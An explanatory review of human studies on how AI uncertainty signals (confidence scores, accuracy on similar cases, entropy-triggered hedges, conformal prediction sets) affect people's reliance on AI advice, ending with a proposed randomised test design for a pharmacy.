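A system can show how often it was right on similar past cases instead of showing a confidence score. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 people who predicted whether someone earned more than $80,000. One group worked alone, and four groups saw the AI's prediction. Of those four, one saw only the prediction, one also saw the AI's overall accuracy of 80%, one also saw its confidence in that prediction, and one also saw both its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people.

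To calculate the AI's accuracy on similar people, the researchers trained a decision tree to predict where the AI would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups, and the display showed the share of the AI's predictions that were right for that person's group. Each participant did ten practice cases and 40 scored ones, with feedback after each. The AI was wrong on eight of the 40. Its confidence and its accuracy on similar people were both below 80% for four of those errors, which was a useful warning, but both were misleadingly above 80% for the other four.

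The team has described the results in two ways. Behzad and colleagues report that any information about the AI's performance improved decisions compared with none. They found that the AI's confidence and its accuracy on similar cases both helped people judge when to follow it, and that accuracy on similar cases helped slightly more. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), a later article about the same 272 people, says that stating overall accuracy did not improve decisions, while accuracy on similar cases did, especially when the AI was wrong but confident.

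The later account of overall accuracy is more plausible, because that figure is the same for every prediction. The claimed advantage on confident errors needs more evidence, since it rests on four cases per person, chosen so that the accuracy on similar people was also misleadingly high. The advantage may have arisen because that accuracy was less extreme than the confidence figure, or because the feedback taught people to interpret it better. Participants' decisions improved, but they did not report understanding the AI better.

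### Asking for help at the right time

Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, found clear gains on a task that people do well. Participants worked with an image classifier that was right 80% of the time. For each of 50 images, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the person had five seconds to decide whether to label the image themselves.

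Each person worked with two equally accurate versions of the classifier. One used its probability for the chosen label to determine when to request help. The other used a kind of correctness probe, a separate network trained to predict whether the label was right. The table shows the averages from the first round of eight people.

| | Class probability | Trained self-assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |
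| Classifier errors the person let through | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Times the person took over from a right label | 9.37 | 4.1 |

The classifier was 80% accurate, so it made ten errors in 50 images. People therefore caught about half of the errors with the first version. With the second, they caught about three quarters while taking over less often in total. Trust was about 34% higher with the trained version, and 52% higher in a second round with eight more people.

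These gains fit the 100-case example, because people who take over are nearly always right when the pictures show clear, single objects such as ships and cats. People labelling every image themselves would probably have been more accurate than the team, so the main benefit was saved effort. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists with AI experience who worked at the laboratory that built the system.

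### Hedges on real errors and hedges triggered by entropy

The human study in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* comes closest to testing entropy itself. A person describes a puzzle piece, and an AI model chooses a piece and places it. The researchers asked the model how likely each available piece was to be the intended one, then computed the entropy of those probabilities. Across GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, this entropy predicted wrong placements with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.66.

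One reason is that adding similar pieces caused errors without raising the entropy much. The models often moved most of their probability to a single wrong piece instead of dividing it among the candidates.

The researchers then showed 210 people recorded exchanges with GPT-4.1 and asked whether they would accept each move. Each person saw one of five versions.

| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
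|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, with hedges on known errors | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Description, with hedges triggered by entropy | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message, with the board visible | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original message, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. The description helped because they could compare it with what they had asked for. Adding hedges to known errors helped further, and people then told right moves from wrong ones about as well as those who could see the board. A real system could not place hedges this way, because that would require knowing which moves were wrong.

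The realistic version added a hedge when the entropy exceeded 1.34 nats (about 1.9 bits). These hedges made the AI sound just as unsure as the hedges on known errors did. People distinguished right from wrong moves less well than with descriptions alone, but the difference was not significant. The realistic version hedged on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. People accepted those right moves 49% of the time, compared with 87% among people who saw the same moves without a hedge.

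GPT-4.1 was right on about 36% of the moves in this study, which limited the harm from false alarms. If it had been right on 90% and people had reacted the same way, they would have responded appropriately (accepting right moves and questioning wrong ones) about 75% of the time with descriptions alone, but 59% with entropy-triggered hedges. Entropy may usually work better than it did here, because GPT-4.1's stated probabilities were no better than chance on the moves chosen for the study. People also judged recordings, so they couldn't ask a question and get a reply.

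An uncertainty measure can rank errors well and still give low uncertainty to some wrong predictions, which people may then accept. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026) tested a measure based on how poorly a neural network reconstructs its input. On blood cell images, the measure detected errors with an AUROC of 0.93. Five medical experts then saw nine predictions with their uncertainty scores: three correct with low uncertainty, three wrong with high uncertainty and three wrong with low uncertainty. The experts agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

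Half of those 30 responses concerned predictions with misleadingly low uncertainty scores, so some of this overreliance is what you would expect if the experts trusted the scores. The experts then saw which parts of the image caused the uncertainty. This tended to raise their confidence in right predictions and lower it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty, but the effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. No group worked without scores, so the study can't show whether the scores themselves helped.

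### Trials of prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, with a larger set indicating more uncertainty. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested these sets in a preregistered randomised trial with 450 people (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). The tasks were to name objects photographed from odd angles and shown for 0.22 seconds, identify the emotion in online comments, and classify names in sentences (for example, as a person or a place).

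For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The researchers matched the two kinds of sets so that they contained the right answer about equally often. The three-answer group therefore shows how much a set helps when its size doesn't depend on the model's uncertainty.

People were significantly more accurate with conformal sets than with three-answer sets on all three tasks, and more accurate than people with no help. Conformal sets helped most when they contained a single answer. When the researchers used a less efficient method for the emotion task, the average set grew from 2.49 to 2.77 answers and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%, close to the 55.4% for three-answer sets. Conformal sets did not consistently make people faster.

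On two of the three tasks, however, people with conformal sets were less accurate than the model alone. For emotions, the model's top answer was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 59.1% for people with its sets. The display didn't show which answer in a set the model ranked highest, so people could not just choose that one. In the object task, people and the model did better together than the model did alone. People were more consistent across kinds of object and could correct some of the model's weak spots, although sets for objects it recognised poorly also lowered their accuracy.

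*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that researchers still know little about how people use these sets, and suggests comparing people's decisions with those that explicit strategies would produce. For the pharmacist, one such strategy might be to accept the answer when a set contains only one, and to look up the options when it contains more.

### Willingness to say "I don't know"

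Uncertainty signals are often meant to make people withhold judgment, and access to AI may make them less willing to do so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so following its advice could not count as sensible delegation.

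The table shows how often people declined. In the last three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No AI | AI | No AI, with money at stake | AI, with money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI, on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers, on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
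| 2: also asked for confidence | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: reminder of the stakes on each question | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer shown automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

Without money at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The people with AI were also far more confident, at 75.9 out of 100 compared with 29.6.

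Financial incentives led people to ask for the AI's advice less often and to get more answers right when they had access to it, but they still rarely declined. The reported averages from the fourth experiment imply that people with AI lost about 39 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 4 cents.

Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test an AI that is usually right or show participants any uncertainty signal, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a low-confidence label would make people decline to answer more often. The experiments do show that a test of such a label should let participants say "I don't know". If everyone has to choose an answer, researchers can't see whether the label encourages people to decline.

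### A minimal test

A pharmacy could test an uncertainty display on past questions whose answers it knows, so no patient is at risk. The test should use questions the developer didn't use to set the warning threshold. It should also include the usual share of AI errors, because extra errors make any warning look more useful than it is.

Everyone gives a first answer, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer or says "I don't know". Participants have their usual reference books. The pharmacy assigns each person at random to one of three groups:

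1. **No signal.** They see only the AI's answer.
2. **Real signal.** They also see the uncertainty display.
3. **Random signal.** They see the same display with the scores shuffled between questions, so the number of warnings is the same but they carry no information.

Comparing the real signal with the random one shows whether people benefit from the information or just from a reminder to be careful. In the 100-case example, suppose the person is right on 85% of the low-uncertainty cases and 75% of the others. If random warnings led them to decide 20 cases themselves, the person and the AI together would get about 86 cases right, compared with 91 using the real signal.

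The main outcome should be the share of right final decisions, or their total cost if some errors are much worse than others. The pharmacy should also record:

- switches to right answers and switches to wrong ones, counted separately
- how often people accept confident errors
- how often they say "I don't know", and whether the AI was right on those questions
- the time they take and the sources they open
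- their trust in the system, as a secondary outcome.

People's first answers show how well they do alone on the high-uncertainty questions. If they do no better than the AI, the display can help only by sending them to a better source. The pharmacy should also calculate how well the AI alone and a fixed rule would have done, such as a rule that accepts the AI's low-uncertainty answers and otherwise uses the person's first answer. These calculations need no further participants.

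The number of participants needed depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose each person answers 40 questions and people's scores have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 87% to 91%, the test needs about 77 people per group, or 231 in total. This allows for two main comparisons, one between the real signal and no signal, and one between the real signal and the random signal. Detecting a rise of two points would take about 305 people per group. A small pilot can measure the standard deviation, which is only assumed here.

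Each participant should get a different set of 40 questions from a larger pool, such as 200, so that a few unusual questions do not decide the result. Before the study starts, the pharmacy should write down which outcomes it will measure and how it will analyze them.

The display is worth adopting if the real-signal group makes better decisions than both other groups. If the real and random signals help equally, a general reminder to check would work as well. If people decide better with the real signal than with the random one, but no better than with no signal, they are using the information, but the display harms their decisions at least as much as the information improves them.
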